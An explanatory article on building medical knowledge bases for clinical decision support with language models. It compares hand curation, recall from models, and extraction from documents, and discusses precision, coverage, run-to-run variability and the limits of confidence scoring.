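# Safety and Reliability of Medical Knowledge Bases Built with General-Purpose Language Models

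## Medical knowledge bases and why language models are used to build them

A medical knowledge base is a store of general statements about medicine, such as which drugs treat which diseases, in a form that software can query. One of its main uses is in clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians advice, alerts or reference information for patient care. From the 1970s onward, experts wrote most of these statements by hand. Developers have begun to obtain them from general-purpose language models. These are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text, produce text in response to a prompt, and were not built specifically for medicine.

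### From a stored statement to advice

A hospital could use a medical knowledge base to find patients with an untreated disease, as *Darth Vecdor* (Handler, 2025) suggests. For example, a patient's record might list type 2 diabetes and a single prescription, for a blood pressure drug. The knowledge base holds the statement "metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes", along with similar ones for insulin and the other diabetes drugs. A query takes the disease from the record, looks up every drug that treats it, and compares that list with the patient's prescriptions. Nothing matches, so the software shows the clinician a notice that the diabetes may be untreated. The clinician may know, however, that the patient manages the condition by diet or gets the drug from another clinic.

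Much decision support works along these lines. Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020), in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, describe rules of the form IF–THEN, an inference engine that applies the rules to the patient's data, and a screen or record system that delivers the result. They set this apart from systems in which machine learning finds patterns in the data and nobody writes the medical knowledge down. For the rule-driven kind, the quality of the advice depends heavily on the stored statements. *Multidisciplinary Development and Initial Validation of a Clinical Knowledge Base*, on software for chronic respiratory disease, *Multidisciplinary Development and Initial Validation of a Clinical Knowledge Base*

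 repeats the view that such software is only as effective as the knowledge base beneath it.

The statement about metformin is a triple: a subject, a relation and an object. Triples connect when they share a concept, so "Type 2 diabetes, has complication, kidney disease" connects to the metformin triple through the disease they share. A large set of such connections forms a network, which developers call a knowledge graph. *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine* (2026), a survey of medical knowledge graphs, covers their use in decision support, predicting outcomes, recommending health measures, tailoring treatment to the individual and answering medical questions.

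The query works only if the record and the knowledge base name the disease in the same way. Clinicians write "T2DM", "type II diabetes" or "adult-onset diabetes", and comparing the words alone would miss some of these. Builders therefore attach terminology codes, which are standard identifiers for medical concepts. ICD-10 classifies diseases (E11 is type 2 diabetes), RxNorm covers drugs, and SNOMED CT covers clinical concepts more broadly.

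Software can also store facts about individual patients as triples, and these are easy to confuse with facts about medicine. *Unlocking Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a graph of 5,973 nodes and 5,963 relationships built entirely from ten patients' records. A mistake in a patient fact such as "this patient has diabetes" concerns only that patient, but the software applies a medical fact such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes" to everyone whose record matches.

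Precision and coverage measure the quality of a set of triples. Precision is the share of stored triples that are correct. Coverage, which many papers call recall, is the share of all correct triples that the knowledge base contains. If a knowledge base holds 100 triples, 85 of them correct, and 170 correct triples of that kind exist, its precision is 0.85 and its coverage is 0.5. Precision is easier to measure because experts can check a sample. Measuring coverage exactly would require a list of all correct triples, which nobody has, so researchers estimate it against a curated knowledge base (a reference graph) or an expert-graded list.

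### Knowledge bases before language models

INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program from the University of Pittsburgh, and its successor Quick Medical Reference (QMR) show how a medical knowledge base is built by hand. Randolph Miller, who joined the project as a medical student in 1973, describes the procedure in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010). A contributor picked a disease, read the textbooks and then 50 to 250 journal articles, and listed the findings that at least two independent groups had observed in patients. This took two to four weeks of full-time work. The average profile held 85 findings, each with one number for how strongly it pointed to the disease and another for how often it occurred. Profiles also held links that resemble triples, such as "alcoholic hepatitis, causes, hepatic encephalopathy". The team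 reviewed each profile in a seminar and tested it on a textbook case, then on harder published ones.

By 1986 the knowledge base described 570 diseases (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, *The INTERNIST-1/QUICK MEDICAL REFERENCE Project*, 1986). Estimates of the total labour differ widely. Miller puts construction and upkeep at about 50 person-years. *Learning a Health Knowledge Graph from Electronic Medical Records* (Rotmensch, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) repeats a figure of about 15 person-years from a 1991 paper. *Robustly Extracting Medical Knowledge from EHRs* (Chen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) gives hundreds of thousands of clinician-hours, which would be well over 50 person-years. Miller's figure seems the most plausible, because the reading alone, at two to four weeks per disease, would take one person 22 to 44 years.

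A medical knowledge base needs updating even after it is complete. Miller found that the known findings of a typical disease change by 1 to 3% a year, whereas the available drugs and preferred treatments have a half-life of a few years. A knowledge base of "drug treats disease" triples is therefore harder to keep current than the diagnostic one that took decades of work at Pittsburgh.

QMR is no longer sold, but companies still employ large editorial staffs to maintain drug databases. Wolters Kluwer, which sells Medi-Span and UpToDate Lexidrug, says its drug information team has more than 150 specialists, over 70 of them pharmacists. Merative reports in its *Micromedex Editorial Process* that its staff monitor about 8,500 journals. These figures come from the companies' own promotional material. Academic projects have also needed many people. About 150 internists built J-CaseMap, a Japanese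 database of causal chains from some 20,000 case-report abstracts, according to *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition*. *An open access medical knowledge base for community driven diagnostic decision support* describes a smaller hand-curated knowledge base that was first intended for trainees in Mozambique and Sub-Saharan Africa and grew to cover over 2,000 diseases and nearly 450 medications.

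Rotmensch and colleagues tried to replace most of this labour with statistics. They searched the records of 273,174 emergency visits to a Boston hospital for the names of diseases and symptoms, skipped mentions that a clinician had negated ("no fever"), and kept 156 diseases and 491 symptoms that occurred often enough. They then fitted three statistical models to find which diseases cause which symptoms.

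The best of the three, called noisy OR, treats each disease as a cause that sometimes fails to produce its symptom. It also allows for a small "leak" probability that the symptom appears with none of the listed diseases present. The probability of the symptom is then:

1 − (1 − leak) × (the product of the failure probabilities of the diseases present)

As a hypothetical example, suppose influenza fails to cause fever 30% of the time, mononucleosis fails 50% of the time, and the leak is 10%. A patient with both diseases then has a fever with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.87. The strength of a link is one minus its failure probability. For appendicitis, the fitted model gave 0.881 for pain and 0.401 for nausea, and the strongest links for each disease went into the graph. Because the model accounts for all of a patient's diseases together, it partly avoids attributing the symptoms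 of one disease to another. The two simpler models were worse at this. They ranked bone loss highly as a symptom of shingles, probably because both are common in old age.

Physicians then graded the suggested links without knowing their source. The noisy OR graph reached a precision of 0.85 at a coverage of 0.6. The evaluation was lenient in ways that raised these scores. The researchers estimated coverage from a pool of links suggested by their two best models and Google's health knowledge graph, so a true link missing from all three did not count as a miss. A link also counted as correct if the physician judged that the symptom "rarely happens". One physician graded everything, and a second regraded 15 diseases, with considerable agreement.

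At a coverage of 0.5, precision was 0.23 when measured against Google's expert-curated graph, but 0.87 in the physicians' grading. Rotmensch and colleagues had expected a gap, because Google's graph is incomplete and the comparison counts every true link missing from it as an error.

They proposed that a clinician review the graph before use and discard the wrong suggestions, fewer than two in ten, which they said would leave perfect precision. That assumes the reviewer catches every error. Discarding links also cannot supply the missing 40%. The graph lacked the characteristic rash of Lyme disease, for example, because clinicians spelled "bull's eye" in so many ways that the search found it fewer than ten times.

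More data did not help much either. Chen and colleagues added 7.4 million notes from the same hospital and nearly all the same patients, but the noisy OR graph did not improve. Errors were more common for diseases whose patients also had several other diseases. The score for obesity was especially low, at 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and coverage.

### Why builders turned to language models

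Language models appeal to builders of medical knowledge bases because they can draft a statement about almost any disease that people have written about, without hospital records or weeks of reading. Rare diseases show the need for such drafts. The National Organization for Rare Disorders, a US patient organisation, lists more than 10,000 rare diseases but has full expert reports on only 1,320. *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes the curated sources in this field as incomplete, uneven, biased toward well-studied conditions and costly to maintain. Handler similarly writes that the Unified Medical Language System, a large US collection that links medical terminologies, has many millions of relationships but still leaves gaps for many healthcare uses.

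Yan and colleagues had four models from 2025 write profiles of those 1,320 diseases. OpenAI o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took about 88 seconds per disease, and Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 took more than 140. At 88 seconds each, writing all the profiles one after another takes about 32 hours, which is less time than a contributor to INTERNIST-1 spent reading about a single disease.

The comparison covers only drafting. Two clinicians reviewed the profiles of four of the 1,320 diseases, a very small sample for judging the rest. Without knowing who or what had written each profile, they rated the models' versions above the expert reports on most criteria. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4's profile of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, presented as routine some diagnostic tests that are unavailable in practice.

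Handler notes that, once the software is running, querying a database can be far cheaper and faster than sending each question to a language model, and also expects a stored graph to be safer. Diao, Tang and Qin (2025) point out that decision support also needs knowledge in structured formats that different systems can exchange, which free text from a model does not provide.

### Recall from the model and extraction from documents

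Builders obtain triples from a language model in two ways. In recall from the model, they ask a question such as "What are the medications that treat type 2 diabetes?" without supplying a source document, so the model answers from what it learned in training. Handler's Darth Vecdor uses this method. In extraction from documents, they give the model a text, such as a guideline or journal article, and ask which statements the text supports.

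The difference matters most when someone checks a triple. A reviewer can compare an extracted triple with its source passage to see whether the passage supports it, although the passage itself may be wrong or out of date. A triple recalled by the model has no source passage, so the reviewer has to find independent evidence. However, recall can supply triples on subjects for which the builder has no suitable documents.

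*Beyond Traditional Diagnostics* (2025) uses a language model to extract a knowledge graph from written introductions to diseases, and a second step merges duplicate concepts. Its case for a knowledge graph starts from the tendency of language models to hallucinate, or produce confident but false or unverifiable statements. Working from a source text limits what the model can invent, but the method still relies on the kind of model whose errors the graph is meant to address.

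Some projects mix the two routes. Yan and colleagues let three of their four models search the web while writing, so those profiles combine retrieved text with what the models had learned in training. The fourth model, DeepSeek R1, had no web search in their setup and produced no references.

Both routes differ from a chatbot that answers a clinician directly. A chatbot writes its answer when the clinician asks, and the clinician reads what the model wrote. With a knowledge base, the model may have finished its work months earlier, and the clinician sees only an alert or a recommendation that a rule has derived from the stored triples. Some hybrid systems use a chatbot that consults a knowledge graph before it answers.

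### Use in clinics in 2026

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that any hospital or vendor has a knowledge base built by recall or extraction in routine clinical use. The published tests were not done in live care. Yan and colleagues tested their knowledge base on 9,290 cases from public benchmarks and on the past records of 511 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, and have released it for others to use. Handler had not formally validated Darth Vecdor's output and intends it for work in which an error would do little harm, such as reviews of care quality with an expert involved.

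Hybrid systems are at a similar stage. *Augmenting large language models with clinical knowledge graph*, a study of fluid therapy around surgery, drew its patient questions from the records of 206 past abdominal operations. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), ten medical professionals worked through simulated cases of a rare hormonal disorder. But companies can adopt these methods without announcing it, so commercial products may use them despite the lack of published reports.

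## Asking a model for what it already knows

Darth Vecdor, Handler's open-source system for extracting knowledge from a language model, can ask the model the same question about thousands of medical terms, one at a time. Handler developed it mainly with GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024.

### How Darth Vecdor produces a triple

The user loads a terminology into a database and chooses part of it, such as SNOMED CT's core list of clinical problems. The user then writes a prompt with a gap for the term, for example "What are the medications that treat ...?" Darth Vecdor fills the gap with each term on the list in turn and sends each prompt to the model. The gap comes at the end where possible, because GPT-4o mini costs less when successive prompts begin with the same words.

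Darth Vecdor also adds instructions on how to format the answer, so that it can split a list into separate items and store each one as a row in a database table. In Handler's example, the subject is the SNOMED CT code for myocardial infarction (a heart attack), the relation is "has complication of", and the object is the text "congestive heart failure". The object starts as text because GPT-4o mini seemed far more likely to invent codes than names. Darth Vecdor later matches the text to a code.

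Users can try to improve the model's first answer in two ways. They can have the model reason before it answers, in which case the software leaves the reasoning out of the knowledge base. They can also put related questions in one prompt. Handler asked what proportions of patients have a mild, moderate and severe course of a disease, and the figures were more likely to add up to 100% when the model gave all three together.

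The software can then ask the model "are you sure?" one or more times and combine the answers. It keeps the most common answer when answers must come from a fixed list, and it can average or add them up when they are numbers. Handler allows several repeats because an earlier experiment found that challenging a model once can make its answers less accurate.

Voting works well against random mistakes. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 20% of the time, and each mistake is independent of the others. The majority of three answers is then wrong only about 10% of the time. But all three answers come from the same model. If training taught it a false link between a drug and a disease, it will tend to repeat the error, and the majority answer will be wrong too.

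Voting also needs a fixed list of possible answers, which an open question about treatments lacks. A builder can avoid this problem by asking about one pair of concepts at a time. *Text-Attributed Knowledge Graph Enrichment with Large Language Models for Medical Concept Representation* (2026) describes a method in which the model receives two medical codes with supporting evidence from patient records and picks a relation from a short list, which includes "no significant relation" and "cannot decide".

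Darth Vecdor also handles answers that are too general, such as "antibiotics" in a list of drugs. Handler coined the word "beceptivity" for how specific an answer is. The model can rate beceptivity in its first answer or in a separate query, or the software can look it up, for example from the term's position in a terminology's hierarchy. If the rating is too low, the software queries the model for more specific items and stores those instead. It reuses the rating for "antibiotics" whenever the word comes up again, but requests new replacements each time, because a urinary tract infection and a staphylococcal skin infection need different antibiotics.

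### Failures during development

Some of the failures Handler lists were medical errors. GPT-4o mini named anticoagulation, which prevents blood from clotting, as a common treatment for haemorrhage, although it is generally a cause of bleeding. It also included radiation therapy in a list of cancer medications.

The model also made mistakes in the form of its answers. It gave broad categories after Handler told it to avoid them, packed several items into one answer, and reworded options it should have copied exactly, writing "broken bone" for "fracture", for example. It kept to the options more reliably when each had a letter it could give as its answer.

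The medical errors are harder to catch than the formatting errors. Software can detect an answer that isn't on the list of allowed options, but the false triple "anticoagulation, treats, haemorrhage" has the same form as a correct one. Asking the model again will expose the error only if it changes its answer.

Handler used the system to generate triples about causes, complications, test findings, physical findings and alternative diagnoses. On informal review, the triples and their matched codes seemed valid "far more often than not". That could mean a precision of 75% or 98%, and Handler left formal validation to later work. Handler also points out that a failed validation would not count against the whole approach, since other prompts, settings or models might succeed. For the same reason, a good result with one model and one relation would not show that others are reliable.

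### A test against a reference graph

Yao, Sannabhadti and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Support Medical Knowledge Imputation?*, compared treatments recalled by language models with those in a reference graph. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, and Perplexity's Perplexity-R1 and Perplexity-Sonar. Perplexity builds Sonar around web search, so Sonar's answers may draw on retrieved pages as well as training.

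The team sampled 30 disease codes from ICD-9-CM, an older version of the ICD, with weights based on how often each code occurred in a Portuguese hospital's records. They built the reference graph by merging several curated sources, then converted its diseases to ICD-9-CM codes and its drugs to Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical (ATC) codes. ATC codes have five levels, from broad groups down to single substances. Metformin, for example, is A10BA02, in group A10 for diabetes drugs. The finished graph contained 105,290 drug–disease relations.

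Each model received three prompts:

- Prompt A gave the ICD code and asked for "the ATC code for the respective disease".
- Prompt B gave the ICD code and asked for all the level 5 ATC codes for the disease.
- Prompt C gave the disease's description as well as its code, and asked for treatments as a list of drug names with ATC codes.

The simplest score was the success rate, the share of answers that held at least one drug on the reference list. The other scores compare two sets. Let G be the set of drugs that the model gives for a disease and K the set in the reference graph. |G| is the number of drugs in G, G ∩ K is the set of drugs in both, and G ∪ K is the set of drugs in either. Then:

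Coverage = |G ∩ K| / |K|

Jaccard similarity = |G ∩ K| / |G ∪ K|

Dice coefficient = 2 × |G ∩ K| / (|G| + |K|)

Suppose the reference graph lists ten drugs for type 2 diabetes, and a model names four, three of which are on the list. The answer counts as a success. Coverage is 3/10, or 0.3. The two lists contain 11 different drugs, so the Jaccard similarity is 3/11, or 0.27. The Dice coefficient is 6/14, or 0.43. Precision is much higher, at 3/4, or 0.75. Jaccard and Dice can also compare two models' answers. If a second model names four drugs and shares three with the first, their Dice coefficient is 6/8, or 0.75.

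The table gives some of the results. R1 and Sonar are the two Perplexity models.

| Prompt | GPT-4o's success rate | Dice between two models | Dice between Sonar and the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77% | 0.32 (R1 and o3-mini) | 0.14 |
| B | 63% | 0.49 (R1 and o3-mini) | 0.06 |
| C | 97% | 0.85 (R1 and Sonar) | below 0.03 |

Coverage was low throughout, with a high of 0.084 for Sonar with Prompt A. Prompt C, the most detailed prompt, produced the closest agreement between models but the poorest match with the reference graph. Its coverage ranged from 0.007 to 0.015, although all four models had success rates above 90%.

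### What the low coverage means

Yao and colleagues see the results as a warning, and suggest that detailed prompts may reinforce biases that the models share. But they did not report precision, and a drug absent from the reference graph may still be correct. A builder therefore cannot tell from the study how many of the recalled triples were false.

The reference lists also seem to have been very long. With Prompt C, more than 90% of each model's answers included at least one listed drug, yet one model's average coverage was only 0.0074. If both figures are simple averages over the 30 diseases, the lists must have averaged at least 120 entries, even if each successful answer contained only one listed drug. Few diseases have that many treatments, though high blood pressure may if every combination pill counts separately.

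Converting between code systems probably lengthened the lists. The four sources of treatment relations contained about 47,000 in total, fewer than half the number in the finished graph. One disease can correspond to several ICD codes, and one drug to several ATC codes. Aspirin, for example, has separate ATC codes for preventing clots and for relieving pain. A model that gives one of these codes gets no credit for the other.

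The prompts also made the task harder. All three asked for ATC codes, and Prompts A and B asked for nothing else. Prompts A and B also identified the disease only by its ICD number, and Prompt A did not mention drugs or treatment. A model could lose credit by misreading the ICD number or by giving the wrong code for the right drug. In a study by Iqbal and colleagues, summarised in the review *Navigating the potential and pitfalls of large language models*, dermatologists approved 98.87% of ChatGPT's medication suggestions but found that some of the ATC codes were wrong.

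A short list of correct drugs also scores badly against a long reference list. If a model lists six drugs, all correct, and the reference list has 120, the coverage is 0.05 and the Dice coefficient is about 0.1. The Prompt C scores were even lower. The models may have named only one or two drugs per disease, many of their codes may have been wrong, or the reference lists may have run to hundreds of entries. The published scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

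Agreement between the models does not show that their answers were correct. Prompt C named the disease in words, so the models at least had the same clear question, and they may simply have listed the same few well-known drugs. They could also have made the same error.

*Large Language Models Meet Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Mechanistically Grounded Therapeutic Prioritization* (2026) used a shorter reference list, curated by physicians, with 1,145 treatments for 91 diseases, or about 13 per disease. A single prompt to GPT-4 recovered only 14% of them, so a long reference list is not the only cause of low coverage. A two-stage prompt that broke the question down by disease mechanism recovered 60%, so a low score with one prompt does not show that the model lacks the information. These figures measure only coverage, and a prompt that draws out longer lists can also bring in more wrong drugs.

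### Why one model's answers vary

Yao and colleagues also ran Prompts A and B repeatedly with Sonar, three times each through the API and three times each through the web chat page. The answers varied between runs, especially on the web page, but they differed more between the API and the web page than between runs on either one. A builder who tests a prompt in a chat window may therefore get different triples when software runs it through the API.

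Much of this variation comes from the way a language model generates text. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. After "metformin", one run might continue with "insulin" and another with "glipizide". Later items depend on earlier ones, so one early difference can change the rest of the list.

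The length of the list also varies between runs. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, asked GPT-4o mini 100 times for facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush. The model gave about 21 triples in 52 runs and about 38 in another 32, so a builder who ran the prompt once could have got either result.

A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, but answers can still differ. Servers process requests in groups, and the grouping can slightly change the rounding in the calculations, which can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost equally probable. Companies also update their models, and a model that searches the web may find different pages.

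*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) measured the variation that remains at temperature 0 by having GPT-4.1 mini build a knowledge base about ancient Babylon ten times. On average, the names in two runs had a Jaccard similarity of 0.33, which for lists of equal length means that they shared about half their names. Raising the temperature to 1 only lowered the average to 0.32. Some of the differences were only in wording, but others were in content. One run gave 14 triples about King Hammurabi, and another gave 40, including all 14.

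Results varied most for obscure subjects. The similarity was 0.22 for names absent from Wikidata, a large public knowledge base, and 0.51 for the quarter of names with the most entries there. If medicine follows the same pattern, triples about rare diseases will be the least stable, and those are the ones builders need most.

Keeping only what several runs share gives a more stable result. When Giordano and Razniewski kept only the names that three runs shared, the proportion with a close match in another set built the same way rose from 58% to 75%. But this discarded about 60% of the names in a typical run.

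Models' answers to medical questions are similarly unstable. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* tested Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o mini and Google's medical model MedGemma 27B. The models' self-consistency scores were only 31 to 43 out of 100 when they had to assign pairs of drugs to categories of interaction. They did better on a narrower question, choosing between two candidate drugs with 82% to 87% accuracy, though guessing would give about 50%.

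### From single questions to a whole knowledge base

While Darth Vecdor needs a list of terms to start from, GPTKB, a series of general knowledge bases led by researchers in Dresden, starts from a single name. For the first version, in 2024, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for triples about Vannevar Bush, picked out the names in the answers, and asked about each of those, repeating this to a depth of ten steps. They collected 101 million triples about 2.9 million subjects in 27 hours for $3,500.

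Collecting so many triples reduced their accuracy. Another language model compared 1,000 of them with the text of web search results and judged 31% true, 61% plausible, 1% implausible and 7% false. The triples were also inconsistent with one another. Of 318,000 triples that named someone's spouse, only 8,000 had a matching triple in the other direction. A medical knowledge base could have the same problem, since asking which drugs treat a disease may give different pairs from asking which diseases a drug treats.

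Using a larger model, GPT-4.1, raised the cost of *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) to $14,000 for 100 million triples. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes the next version, which used GPT-5.1 and was smaller but far more accurate. It contains 38.4 million triples and cost about $7,000. Human checkers judged 94.5% of 200 sampled triples true and 2% false. If the sample is representative, roughly 770,000 triples in the knowledge base are false.

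The rise from 31% to 94.5% overstates the improvement in the models, because the checks differed. The 2024 evaluation relied on five short search results per triple. In 2026, human checkers judged one sample and a search agent judged another. The agent also had a description of each subject, which helped because many triples are clear only if the reader knows exactly which person, place or thing they describe. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that without the description, the share of triples the agent judged true fell from 92.8% to 80%, and the share it judged false rose from 0.5% to 7.7%.

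GPTKB 2.0 also has two limits that would matter in medicine. Its triples carry no references. Its contents date from the model's training, so updating them means rerunning the process with a newer model or adding a separate way to find outdated facts.

Since November 2026, anyone has been able to build a knowledge base of this kind in a web browser. Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB Studio*, describe a free tool that works with many models and lets the user choose the topic. They stress that it does not guarantee correct triples. In one of their examples, GPT-6-Luna placed the wings of San Francisco's Transamerica Pyramid near its base instead of near the top. The tool also merges different names for the same thing, and 78% of the 61 merges they checked were correct. Most of the incorrect merges joined related but distinct things. In a medical knowledge base, a merge like that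 could list one disease's treatments under another.

### Tests of 2026 models

There appears to be no published test of medical recall with a 2026 model. The closest evidence covers general subjects. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) tested 20 models in September and October 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not GPT-6. They asked each model for all the facts it could give about a subject and compared the resulting triples with Wikipedia and other web pages.

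Precision was often high, but coverage was low. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 89% precision and 25% coverage. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest coverage (35%), but its precision was only 64%. GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, had the highest precision (93%) because it gave few triples, but its coverage was only 9%. As in the study by Yao and colleagues, the reference was broad, which lowers the coverage figures. It held about 110 facts per subject, many of which a sensible summary would leave out.

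The prompt shifted the balance between precision and coverage. Asking GPT-5.4 for more triples raised its coverage from 21% to 27% and lowered its precision from 78% to between 71% and 73%. Restricting the models to a fixed list of relations raised precision but lowered coverage. People who build medical knowledge bases may see the same effect, because they usually work with a fixed set of relations, such as "treats" and "causes".

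Giordano and Razniewski also gave three models the names of 100 things that do not exist and told them to return an empty list for any subject they did not know. GPT-5.4 produced triples for 22 of the names, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. Medical terms are real, but a system that works through a whole terminology will reach many that were rare in the model's training text. For some of these, the model may invent an answer instead of returning an empty list.

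## Extracting triples from medical documents

Extraction usually starts with a clinical guideline, a research abstract or a patient record. Most systems then split the text, identify the entities in it, propose relations between them, merge duplicates and resolve conflicts.

### One sentence through the pipeline

Suppose a guideline contains the sentence "Offer metformin to adults with type 2 diabetes, and stop it if they develop severe kidney impairment."

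The software first cuts the guideline into passages. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, cut Chinese diabetes guidelines into 1,905 passages of about 300 characters and stored each with its headings and an identifier. Cutting can separate words that depend on each other. If a new passage began with the advice about kidney impairment, worded as "Stop it if ...", the model could not tell what "it" was. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?*, reduce this problem by giving the model three sentences at a time, with the previous three as context. Splitting the text into flat segments also cannot fully capture the logic that runs across a guideline's sections, according to *MED-COPILOT* (2026), which describes a graph built from 118 World Health Organization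 guidelines and 525 from the UK body NICE.

The next step is to identify the entities, which here are metformin, type 2 diabetes and severe kidney impairment. Some builders leave this to the language model. *MedKGent* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a specialised tool, PubTator3, which marks diseases, chemicals, genes and three other types of entity and gives each entity an identifier. If the tool misses an entity, no triple can contain it.

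The language model then proposes relations between the entities, often from a fixed list. For the metformin sentence, it might propose these four triples:

| Triple | Supported by the sentence | Medically true |
|---|---|---|
| metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes | Yes | Yes |
| metformin, contraindicated in, severe kidney impairment | Yes | Yes |
| metformin, causes, severe kidney impairment | No | No |
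| metformin, causes, diarrhoea | No | Yes |

The triple about causing kidney impairment is a misreading, because the sentence connects the drug with the condition but not as cause and effect. The triple about diarrhoea is true, since diarrhoea is a common side effect of metformin, but the passage does not mention it, so the model must have added it from its training.

A model may also repeat mistakes in the examples it is given in the prompt. In *Large Language Model–Driven Knowledge Graph Construction in Sepsis Care*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4 two worked examples. One of them lists the fungus Candida albicans as a "biomarker" of fungal infection, although the accompanying text describes it as the main cause.

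Another passage might yield "metformin hydrochloride, used for, T2DM", which the software should recognise as a duplicate of the first triple. Builders look for duplicates by comparing wording or matching terms to a terminology. Hu and colleagues also merged relations they considered equivalent, including the Chinese phrases for "may lead to" and "leads to", so the merged relation no longer distinguishes a possibility from a certainty.

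Finally, two passages may give different relations for the same pair of entities. MedKGent keeps only one relation per pair and uses the language model to select it. This prevents contradictions but can delete true triples. For example, the heart drug flecainide treats some irregular heart rhythms and can also cause them. If both triples used the same term for the rhythm disorder, the graph would lose either the treatment or the warning.

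### The main measurements

*GraphMERT* (Belova, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared a small model trained for extraction with several general-purpose models. The table shows its results alongside those of three other studies.

| Study | Extracting model | What the judge assessed | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 2,767 triples from 1,000 research abstracts | Two experts | Over 86% valid |
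| Belova and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 515,460 triples from diabetes abstracts | Qwen3-32B | 40.2% supported |
| Belova and colleagues | GraphMERT, helped by Qwen3-32B | 138,201 triples from diabetes abstracts | Qwen3-32B | 69.8% supported |
| Belova and colleagues | Grok 4 Fast | 100,000 triples from diabetes abstracts | Qwen3-32B | 79.4% supported |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4 | Entities in the records of 61 patients | One expert | F1 score of 76.8 out of 100 |
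| Hu and colleagues | Qwen3-Max, GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 | 1,888 triples from a 2024 diabetes guideline | Experts | 47.6% correct in the best of three groups |

These figures cannot be ranked because the samples come from different kinds of text, some of the judges were people while others were language models, and the relations differ in difficulty. MedKGent has 12 relations, while Hu and colleagues worked with 538. The most common relation in MedKGent's graph is "associate", which covers complex or unclear relationships. A triple such as "metformin, associate, kidney impairment" is easier to get right than one that specifies whether the drug causes the condition or is unsafe in it, but the vague triple is of little use to software that advises clinicians.

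The studies also used different standards of correctness. Zhang and colleagues told their judges to assess each triple against the abstract it came from. A triple counted as valid if it was "likely correct", even when the relation was imprecise. Their 86% result therefore measures how well the triples reflect the abstracts, and a triple that repeats an abstract's mistake counts as valid.

### Supported by the text or medically true

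Belova and colleagues scored the same triples in two ways. In one test, the judge accepted a triple only if the source text supported it. In the other, the judge could also accept a triple as general medical truth, which raised Qwen3-32B's score from 40.2% to 48.1% and GraphMERT's from 69.8% to 72.2%.

The gap widened after Belova and colleagues removed triples that failed a separate check on the use of relations. Of the remaining Qwen3-32B triples, 55.6% had support in the text and 71.9% passed when general truth also counted. Roughly one in six therefore seems to have passed only because the judge used knowledge from outside the text. This suggests that the model often added information from its training, even though it had a text to work from.

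A model can also give the wrong answer by following the text. Belova and colleagues wrote a short passage that described chronic kidney disease as a renal disorder, but also said that brain imaging studies "place observable findings at the cerebellar gray matter". They asked four models to complete the triple "chronic kidney disease, has finding site, ..." from the passage. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the brain region, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the expected answer, the kidney. Gemini's answer conflicts with the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) but stays close to the wording of the passage.

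Reference labels can also conflate the two standards. Chen and colleagues give an example from a general dataset, a sentence about a Pakistani footballer who plays for the national team. The reference answer includes "place of birth, Pakistan", which the sentence does not support. GPT-4 left out the birthplace and gave his team instead, and automatic scoring marked the answer down.

### Confidence scores in MedKGent

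Zhang and colleagues used MedKGent to extract triples from about 10 million abstracts published between 1975 and 2023. They ran it with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. The model processes each abstract 50 times at a temperature of 0.7, so that its answers vary. Each triple's confidence score is the share of runs that produce it, rounded down to a multiple of 0.05. MedKGent discards triples that score below 0.6.

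When a later abstract yields the same triple, the score goes up:

New score = 1 − (1 − old score) × (1 − score from the later abstract)

If the old score is 0.7 and the later abstract scores 0.9, the new score is 1 − 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.97. Three abstracts that each score only 0.6 give a combined score of 0.94.

The formula treats each score as the probability that the triple is correct and assumes that errors in different abstracts are independent, but neither assumption is safe. As with the voting in Darth Vecdor, repetition does not expose a consistent mistake, so a misreading that the model makes in all 50 runs gets a score of 1. If the model misreads a common phrase in the same way in many abstracts, the triple's score also rises with each one. Zhang and colleagues list calibration among the problems that need more work. If the scores were calibrated, about 90% of triples scored 0.9 would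 be correct.

Agreement between papers can also mislead. In the 1990s, many papers reported that hormone replacement therapy after menopause seemed to prevent heart disease, but large trials later found no such benefit. Each early paper would raise the score of the triple "hormone replacement therapy, prevents, heart disease". A later paper that found no benefit could not lower it, because the formula only raises scores and none of the 12 relations records that a treatment failed. At most, such a paper might lead the model to replace "prevent" with another relation.

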